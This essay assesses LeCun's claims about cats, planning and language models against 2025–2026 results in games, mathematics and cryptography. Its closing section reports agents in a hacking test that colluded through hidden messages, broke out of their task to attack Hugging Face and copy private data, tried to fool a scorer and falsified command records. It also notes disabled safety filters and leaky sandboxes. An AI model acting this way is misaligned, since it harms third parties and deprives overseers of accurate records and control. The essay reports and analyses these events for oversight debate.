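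The early failures may have had more to do with visual perception than with planning. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released around the time of the launch, completed every level of all five. Some of the original puzzles depend on shapes and have no exact text equivalent, so the text versions may have been easier in other ways too.

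ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what a cat has to deal with. Its games are two-dimensional, take place on a grid, and don't change until the player moves. They show that an AI system can discover unfamiliar rules and plan with them, but they don't test whether it could do the same with a physical object such as a wobbling shelf. According to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, ARC Prize is preparing a fourth version, due in early 2027, for problems that require new ideas.

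### Memory

The games also provide unusually clear evidence about memory, because the same model can play under different conditions. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, software keeps the model's earlier reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long.

| Model | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
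| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures are from Faisal. OpenAI had noticed the effect in July, when two settings of this kind tripled GPT-5.6's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). LeCun was therefore right to list memory as a separate ability, because a capable network plays much worse without enough of it. But engineers supplied the missing memory with ordinary software, without needing a new kind of network.

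An AI system can remember things in three main ways. The simplest is its context, the text it takes in before producing the next token. By 2024 Google offered a context of a million tokens, enough for several long novels. But a model doesn't use all of its context equally well. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked about it in different words. For example, they might write that a character lived next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, and ask which character had been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% with short texts to 70% with texts of 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models' accuracy fell by more than half. Answering such questions takes something close to the associative memory that LeCun wants machines to have.

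An agent can save notes and files that last for years and search them later. One prize-winning entry in the 2026 ARC Prize gives a model the complete history of what it has seen and done, and lets it search this history with code. Such a record is far more accurate than a cat's memory. But the agent has to know what to look for, whereas a cat that has burnt its paw on a stove avoids the stove without having to search for the memory.

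The third way is to change the network's parameters, as its original training did. Doing this continually is difficult. Researchers have known since the 1980s that training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier, which they call catastrophic forgetting. Training on a text once also teaches a network surprisingly little. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a small language model on short passages, then asked it questions about them without showing the text. Training on the passages raised its score only from 32.7% to 33.5%. The researchers then trained the model to write its own training material, such as lists of what each passage implied, and training on that raised the score to 47%. When the model was trained on one passage after another, it started to forget the earlier ones.

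Agents that keep notes can therefore accumulate facts, but the network's own skills usually stay the same until its developers release a new version. This matters most for abilities that are hard to put into words. An agent can write down a supplier's new address, but a note about how to catch a falling glass would be of little use to a robot.

### The dishwasher

In 2023, LeCun used the dishwasher as an example of what AI could not do. Companies have since made it a favourite demonstration for household robots.

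In October 2025, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist tried NEO, a $20,000 household robot from the company 1X. The robot took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, and a person was controlling it remotely the whole time. In January 2026, another company, Figure, showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher without remote control. It walked around a kitchen and carried out 61 actions in four minutes.

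Figure's video shows that a machine can now do this job, which LeCun said in 2023 that none could. It does not show how often the robot breaks a plate or how well it would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun said a ten-year-old could learn the job in ten minutes, whereas Figure used more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement just to teach the robot to move and keep its balance.

In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence tested how well such skills transfer by putting robots running its model π0.5 in homes that had not contributed any training data. The robots put dishes in the sink and tidied bedrooms, with some failures. The company found that they did better in new homes when the training data covered more homes. With data from about 100, they did roughly as well as robots that had trained in the test home. Language models improved in a similar way, by learning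 from so many examples that a new case was rarely very different from all of them. Robots may improve the same way, but somebody has to record their movements, and no collection of those recordings is as large as the supply of text on the internet.

### The teenager who learns to drive

Driverless cars are further along. By February 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. By September 2025 its cars had covered 127 million miles without a driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

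LeCun's claim was about learning, which the cars do far worse than people. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, its cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. A teenager who practises for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. The cars had driven over 30,000 times as far on public roads alone.

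The comparison slightly favors the teenager. As LeCun himself points out, a teenager has spent at least 15 years learning how objects and people move before the first driving lesson. Teenagers are also still poor drivers after 20 hours, and Americans aged 16 to 19 have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as older drivers. Waymo, meanwhile, has to train its system only once for its whole fleet.

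Unfamiliar situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. The company had programmed them to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they often sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed. A new driver who had never seen a dark traffic light would probably have copied the other drivers.

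### Compared with a cat

None of these tests has a score for cats, so any comparison has to combine results from different experiments, but some differences are large enough to leave little doubt.

| Ability | Compared with a cat |
|---|---|
| Moving through a cluttered, unfamiliar place | Below |
| Learning a physical skill from little practice | Below |
| Keeping track of hidden objects by sight | Probably below in 2025, and current models have no published score on IntPhys 2 here |
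| Remembering facts and events | Above, if the system can keep and search records |
| Improving through experience after training | Below for physical skills |
| Discovering the rules of an abstract game | Above |
| Planning a long series of steps on a computer | Above |
| Planning physical actions in a new place | No shared test |

Height is one of the few things researchers can measure the same way for a cat and a robot. In 2023 Ziwen Zhuang and colleagues taught a small four-legged robot to climb onto obstacles 40 centimetres high, about one and a half times its own height. A healthy cat can jump to about a metre and a half, five or six times its height at the shoulder. Robots have improved since, but a cat also chooses where to land.

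AI agents now reason so much better than cats that the comparison has little point. No cat has consistently chosen the right one of two crossed strings, while agents work out the rules of unfamiliar games and do advanced mathematics and long programming tasks. A defender of the comparison could say that these are human specialities and that cats reason well about their own affairs. That may be true, but the claim in the *Wall Street Journal* was that cats can reason and plan and the leading models can't.

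The uneven results also count against LeCun's theory of how these abilities depend on each other. He expected planning and reasoning to require a world model learned from the senses, so a machine would have to understand falling cups before it could plan a trip. Language models learned to plan in words, code and simple games while they could still do little better than guess about video. A world model learned from video may still be the best way to make a capable robot, but an AI system does not need one to carry out a long plan on a computer.

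## 2025 and 2026: Mathematics, software and the record of the predictions

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of the claim that language models only regurgitate their training text, because nobody has written down the answers. In 2026, people working with AI systems solved two of the most famous ones.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

Engineers and forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate how fluids move, for example around an aircraft wing or in the atmosphere. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down under these equations, with its speed becoming infinite at some point. Real fluids don't do this, so a breakdown would expose a flaw in the equations. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, including this one. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one.

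On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an unreleased model had proved that such a breakdown can happen. The proof covers a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 agents in the work. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

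Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account of the work. The agents reached their result 88 hours after the first of them started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. At the public price for Astra's output, which Willison uses as a guide, 130 billion tokens would cost about $6.5 million.

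Howlett explains in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the approach the agents used, in which an outside force drives the fluid to a breakdown. The agents made it work on a problem that the two had not solved. OpenAI's staff chose the problem and passed useful ideas between groups of agents. One staff member, Dan Roberts, compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

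There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had worked on related problems for about a year using Claude and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. In August they made a breakthrough on the Euler equations, a simpler relative of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours of their success. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts they had put into Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work. It said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

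If that happened, the model may have had a head start. But no one has shown that it had a finished proof to repeat, because the result Buckmaster and Alpöge released in September was about the Euler equations. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that its model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, though its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the pair announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own on 20 November. It drew little attention because Alpöge announced something bigger the same day.

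### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula known since the nineteenth century estimates how many primes there are below any number. For a million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the error in the estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000.

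Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. Few people expected one so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that the forecasting site Metaculus had estimated a date in the 2040s as recently as July, and about 2035 just before the announcement. Some forecasters had probably not updated their entries for months. However, AI had already made progress on the problem. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions an earlier AI proof that limited how far the zeros could be from where Riemann expected them.

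Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in that language, and published no paper with it. He first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

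No person could read that much code in a day, but volunteers could check it by computer. They confirmed the proof on 21 November in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of them compiled the code without errors. To make sure that it proved the right theorem, they used two independent tools to compare what Alpöge had proved with the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library. They then ran several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, in case one had a fault. Two of these programs come with proofs, based on ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

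Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

### What Alpöge and Claude each did

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler, related problem. To prove a limit on how many points could satisfy an equation, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that was zero several times over at every such point, as *x*² is zero twice over at 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times over at each point, there can be at most 100 points, and more repeats would lower that limit further.

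Stepanov's method was hard to use on ordinary primes because mathematicians test for repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and nobody knows a simple way to take the derivative of a whole number. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified case. His search for a way to carry them over to the real problem led to chaining together many copies of a construction called a theta lift, each of which would stand in for one repeat. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* links to study the primes up to *X*, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge singled out this proposal as the one detail that would astonish other mathematicians.

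In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge said he "guided us to the right situation" and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also acknowledged that he had little expertise in some of the mathematics Claude used. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, but his account fits the fact that he released a proof he could not yet fully explain.

The proof is strong evidence against the claim that language models only regurgitate. Claude had surely read a lot about theta lifts and Stepanov, but nobody had combined them in this way. Aaronson meant his title as a joke about people who call such systems stochastic parrots, but many readers took it literally and scolded him for insulting the models.

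The Lean code is also a very large piece of software, and it shows why LeCun's argument from compounding errors fails when errors can be corrected. If each of the 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected mistake, the chance of a correct proof would be about 1 in 24 million. The proof is correct because Lean rejects faulty steps, and the writer can retry each one until it works.

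LeCun could object, as he does about search, that a model connected to a proof checker is no longer a pure language model. But the idea of a chain with √*X* links must have come from a network that predicts tokens, because Lean can only fill in routine steps and reject bad ones.

### The HAWK signature scheme

Cryptography is another test, because designers invite experts to attack a new scheme before anyone relies on it. HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message or software update comes from the right sender. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist attacks by quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review.

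On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. A model called Claude Mythos Preview found the attack with one researcher in 60 hours of work, and the usage cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so if a scheme should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break, halving its strength reduces that to 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

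Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one's data at risk. A researcher took part, so the attack doesn't show what the model could have done alone. But specialists had been looking for such a weakness without finding one, which makes it hard to argue that the model was repeating something it had read.

### Research work without an answer key

A computer can check a proof, and anyone can test whether an attack on a signature scheme works. Much of the work in an office or laboratory has no such test. Epoch AI therefore gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. It published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

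No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a serious weakness in a system that has to correct itself, because it will not fix work it already rates as good.

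Epoch's tasks come from one organisation, and its own staff scored the results. Even so, the result differs sharply from METR's finding in the same month that models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation tasks with checkable answers. Calling the models "autocomplete" explains neither result, since the same models predicted tokens in both. The gap is consistent with how developers now train models, using methods that work best when a computer can check the answers.

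### Whether the mathematician was essential

Gary Marcus, who had collected the failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3, called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing". But Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* that current AI could not have solved the problem alone, though many people on social media thought it had. In his view, a brilliant mathematician guided a long collaboration, and a system with general intelligence would not have needed the guidance.

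Marcus is right about how this proof came about. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student, and he knew which simplified case to study. A less skilled person with the same model might have made no progress. But Claude's need for expert guidance doesn't show that its part was minor or that it is just an autocomplete program, because mathematicians also rely on collaborators, and doctoral students on supervisors.

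Other results from the same autumn needed much less guidance. In October, OpenAI released solutions to 377 open questions, most of them produced from a single prompt (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizing Quanta's reporting). These problems were far less famous than the Riemann Hypothesis. The Navier–Stokes run needed a level of guidance somewhere between these results and the Riemann work, since OpenAI's researchers spent days on it instead of months.

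If Marcus is right about the current limits, experts who steer the model should keep producing the hardest results, and amateurs with the same model should not be able to match them. If a system solved one of the four remaining Millennium problems from one prompt, he would be wrong about the systems of that time. A solution alone would not settle the question, because the model may have had a lot of help. After the Riemann proof, the odds on real-money prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP, one of the four, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction.

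Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the methods should extend to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at building AI. If he is right, AI should progress rapidly in software and chip design and more slowly on tasks like Epoch's. If models soon meet Epoch's standard too, both he and Marcus will have underestimated how widely the skill carries over.

### Proof without understanding

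A different objection is that people gain little from a proof they cannot follow. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians have always needed proofs to be intelligible and easy to share. A reader can then see why a theorem is true without having to trust anyone, and can use the ideas elsewhere. A formal proof guarantees that each step follows from the last, but a reader gets no such insight from 17 million lines of it.

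Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had made a similar case after the Navier–Stokes result. In their declaration, which appears in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they say that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that a flood of true-or-false answers could harm mathematics.

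These complaints are about what people understand, and they don't support the idea that the models are incapable. The medallists are worried because the models succeed. Citing "proof without understanding" to show that Claude is autocomplete confuses the reader's understanding with the model's.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether Alpöge should have waited to release the proof. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof he did not fully understand. Another number theorist, Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. He compares the discovery to finding a book in a vast library and taking it off the shelf so that everyone can try to read it. He later agreed with a critic that this comparison made Alpöge sound too passive.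 Forshaw (2026) writes in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award the $1 million prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

If De Toffoli and Duede are right that the triumph is empty, the proof should remain isolated, with few mathematicians able to use its ideas. Early signs suggest that this will not happen. Within two days, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the main step of the proof to 13 statements in more familiar terms, without proving any of them. By 25 November he was checking a shortened version of the Lean proof. The objection will be much weaker if, in ten years, graduate students are learning the argument from a textbook.

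### The record of the predictions

The table lists claims by people who have used one of the two comparisons. Marcus is included because he has called language models "autocomplete on steroids". The claims were chosen because they are well known or precise, so counting how many were right or wrong would not measure anyone's general accuracy.

| Date | Claim | Test | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
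| January 2022 | LeCun: even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would not learn that an object moves with the table it is on | A text-only model answers new versions of the question | Wrong |
| June 2022 | Marcus: in 2029 AI will not be able to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | AI converts proofs chosen at random | Open until 2029, but looks likely to be wrong |
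| March 2023 | LeCun: autoregressive models are "doomed" because their errors build up | Such models stay unable to do long tasks | Wrong in practice so far; he gave no date |
| June 2023 | LeCun: AI cannot load a dishwasher | A robot does it without remote control | True then, but a robot did it in January 2026 |
| June 2023 | LeCun: a ten-year-old can learn that job in ten minutes and AI cannot | A robot learns it from as little practice | Held |
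| 2023 | LeCun: no car can teach itself to drive in about 20 hours, as a teenager can | A car does so | Held |
| July 2023 | Clegg: Meta's models are "far, far, far short" of threatening human survival | One of those models causes a catastrophe | Held for the models he was discussing |
| 2023 | LeCun: something better will replace language models within five years | Developers stop building their main systems around them | Open until 2028 |
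| October 2023 | LeCun: debate about extinction is premature until a design rivals a cat at learning | None; this is a judgement about priorities | Cannot be scored |
| July 2024 | Hassabis: AI is not at cat intelligence "as a general system" | None that people agree on | Too vague |
| October 2024 | LeCun: models seem to reason when they are regurgitating | A model helps solve a problem that had no known solution | Wrong as a general rule |
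| October 2024 | LeCun: leading models lack the ability to plan | A model makes and carries out a plan in an unfamiliar setting | Wrong for tasks on a computer |
| January 2025 | LeCun: the current kind of model has three to five years left | Developers stop building their main systems around it | Open until 2028–2030 |
| January 2025 | LeCun: no robot can do what a cat can do | A robot matches real cats in unfamiliar rooms | Held, though nobody has run the full test |
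| March 2025 | LeCun: a language model is "not a system that can invent solutions to new problems" | A model supplies a new idea that experts accept as important | Wrong |
| April 2026 | LeCun: language models will not lead to human-level intelligence | One matches people in every kind of mental work | Open, and depends on what counts as a language model |

LeCun made the claim about invention on the *Big Technology* podcast, where he said that using a language model might feel like having a person with a PhD beside you, but that the model would really be a huge memory with good retrieval. He was proved wrong within about 16 months, when Anthropic published the attack on HAWK. A weaker claim would have held up better, since Epoch found that models tend to reuse old ideas in research, and OpenAI's agents used a method that people had developed. Models can invent solutions, but less reliably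 than the best people, and in the most famous case an expert guided them.

LeCun has set several deadlines for his forecast that language models will become obsolete. In 2023 he told The Hub it would happen within five years, or by 2028. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025 he said three to five years, which means between January 2028 and January 2030. He repeated "three to five years" at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology later that year, which moves the last date to late 2030. The earliest deadline is still about 2028, but the latest has moved back by more than two years. None has passed, so it is too early to call the forecast a failure.

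As of December 2026, there is little sign that LeCun's prediction will come true by 2028. The leading public systems are all language models, and most of the JEPA systems that follow written instructions still use a language model to process them. LeCun's wording in 2025 did allow language models a smaller role, since he said only that nobody sensible would use them "as the central component" of an AI system. If developers add a world model to a language model, both sides may say they were right, but LeCun would have a good case only if the world model did most of the planning.

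LeCun's claims about bodies and about how quickly machines learn have mostly held, while his claims about what a model can do with words, code and mathematics have mostly failed. Forecasters with no attachment to his theory were also wrong about mathematics, expecting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. His error there is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than the failure of a claim he derived directly from it, such as the one about tables.

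### From a design to a robot

The only version of the cat claim in the table that is both clear and still true is about robots. LeCun's wording has changed several times. In the Financial Times in October 2023, he compared a cat's ability to learn with a design that somebody might one day produce. By October 2024 he was telling his audience at Columbia that existing AI understood the world less well than a housecat. *The Wall Street Journal* made the claim broader still in its headline. He compared cats with robots in January 2025 and again in a post on 4 July 2026.

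Each version needs different evidence to refute it. A plan for a machine that learns as efficiently as a cat could refute the first, even if nobody built the machine. The second covers chatbots and agents, so a system that plans well on a computer counts against it, and progress in mathematics is strong evidence against it. Only a robot that can climb, jump and find its way around an unfamiliar house would refute the third, so progress in mathematics is irrelevant to it.

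There is a good case that LeCun was clarifying what he had meant all along. He stressed the physical world to both Fridman in 2022 and Manyika in 2026. He was also talking about robots in January 2025, before the results in mathematics, so he did not adopt the narrower claim in response to them.

The change is, however, a retreat on reasoning and planning. In 2024 LeCun included both among the four abilities he said language models lacked, and he did not limit them to robots or physical tasks. Since then, models have planned their way through unfamiliar games and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A comparison with robots leaves out these two abilities, half of the original claim. He could have said openly that he had been wrong about them and right about the physical world.

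The robot version also doesn't support LeCun's 2023 argument that worry about extinction was premature, because the systems that worry people most run on computers and act through networks.

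## 2026: Agents break into other systems, and the argument changes

In spring 2026, LeCun still judged how dangerous language models were by how intelligent he thought they were. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that he did not consider them intelligent, so "I don't see them as dangerous" (*The entire industry is digging the same trench*). In July, AI agents broke into another company's computers, although nobody had told them to.

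### The Hugging Face incident

While taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, each in its own sandbox, and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

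The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading records of what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for each other. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They got deep into its internal systems and copied private data before the company shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not know about this at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

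The agents were trying to pass the test. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into using the intended flaw, and agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within four hours they had found a way to work out the flag for any task (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Much of what they did next was meant to fool this scorer, and the most common reason they gave for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked.

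OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

### Harm from a system "below a cat"

This incident does not test LeCun's 2023 argument, which was about extinction. Nobody died, and the agents were pursuing a test score. The incident does count against his simpler claim to Handelsblatt that systems without intelligence are not dangerous, because these agents did harm even though by his ranking they were less intelligent than a cat.

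The attack also relied on memory and planning, two of the four abilities that LeCun had said language models lack. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent divided the work of fooling the scorer into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had done work that could be traced to those assignments. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. This coordination was far beyond what a cat can do, though much of the effort was wasted on a check that did not exist.

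The agents behaved much like Russell's coffee robot, which did harm only to complete its task. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and METR found that when they reasoned about falsifying their records, the aim was to trick the scorer. Hinton, who briefed US senators on AI in September, said of today's systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

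### LeCun blames the sandboxes

In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He called the incidents "totally preventable", saying that the sandboxes "were leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI laboratories did not understand cybersecurity. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken a similar view in September, when he called the attack the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

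LeCun's argument about the sandboxes concerns engineering and oversight, and it does not depend on the agents being unintelligent. A leaky sandbox is a problem however intelligent the system inside is, and a more intelligent system is more likely to find the leak.

### Did the agents do what they were asked?

Taken literally, LeCun's claim is wrong. Each agent had instructions to use only the intended flaw and a warning that it would fail if it used any other method. METR found that the agents discussed this rule extensively and went to great lengths to get around it. They also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents that were already using the message board joined in. At least one refused, concluding that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment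 on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

LeCun may have meant that the agents did what their training had rewarded, which was getting a high score. That is more plausible, but it is also what worries people like Russell and Hinton, because an agent can then pursue its reward in ways its developers have forbidden. Another possible explanation is that some agents treated messages from other agents as instructions, since an OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to work together in some situations. OpenAI's terms did not allow METR to investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

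### The case for better engineering

LeCun's claim about the sandboxes is better supported. OpenAI had given the agents a shared tool for downloading software, which did not hide users' activity from one another. For the test, the company had turned off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, from helping with hacking. METR thinks such filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The impossible tasks gave agents a strong reason to cheat, and one commenter on the forum said researchers should stop using ExploitGym immediately.

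OpenAI had also had a warning on 4 July, when agents overloaded the shared tool so badly that it stopped working. The company investigated, paused several tests and fixed a weakness that had let agents take control of the tool. It allowed testing to resume on 7 July.

Anthropic's experience gives LeCun some further support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

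That search is only partly reassuring, because an earlier one missed the fourth case and Claude itself did much of the checking. Also, if a model had no way out of its sandbox, its behavior there doesn't show whether it would leave if it could. Still, these cases are strong evidence that a few avoidable mistakes caused most of the trouble. If companies corrected those mistakes, agents like those of July 2026 might do much less damage.

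### Why "preventable" may not be enough

OpenAI repaired one fault in early July, but within about a day of the restart, agents had found a new way to communicate. Most accidents look preventable in hindsight, but developers have to find the weaknesses before the agents do.

Engineers also need accurate records of what went wrong. METR found that in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records it studied, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples it found were small, obvious tests of the technique. An agent that used it more skilfully could hide the behaviour that engineers were trying to prevent.

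LeCun's new argument also weakens the one he made in 2023, when he trusted developers to test dangerous machines in sandboxes first. Three years later he said that one of the world's richest AI companies had built its sandboxes horribly. If he is right, his earlier confidence in developers was misplaced, and there is a good case for having outsiders inspect their work.

METR's account has limits too. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the list of questions, and it could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators could not question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. They also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to analyse it. In one case the model did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The counts of agents and messages are therefore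 more reliable than the conclusions about motive, and the agents may have tried to deceive people more often than METR found.

One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. LeCun would presumably agree that OpenAI should have stopped the attack. The two disagree about whether developers will get better at containing agents faster than agents get better at escaping.

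### A measured form of the reassurance

At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, LeCun still argued that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity and that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to iNews24 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* ("Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction"). He added that, outside mathematics and software development, AI only reproduced knowledge that people had already built up. This was a more careful claim than he had made in 2024, but its exception for software development includes breaking into computers, the ability that made the July attack possible.

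He may well be right that today's systems could not take control of humanity. METR came to a similar conclusion about Anthropic's models, but on different evidence. In August, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses three ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. They could pursue aims their developers did not intend (misalignment), automate AI research, or help people make chemical or biological weapons.

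Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be low for the models it had on 15 July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this was the best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

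METR and LeCun therefore both offer the reassurance that the systems can't yet do enough to be a catastrophic threat. But METR bases its judgement on capability evaluations, which test a model on specific tasks. In June, for example, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions. On a separate research task, it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D" on advanced projects lasting several weeks. It also warned that its tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of what the model could do.

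Other people can check a conclusion like this, which they can't do with the cat comparison. If Mythos 5 completed such a project without help, METR would be wrong.

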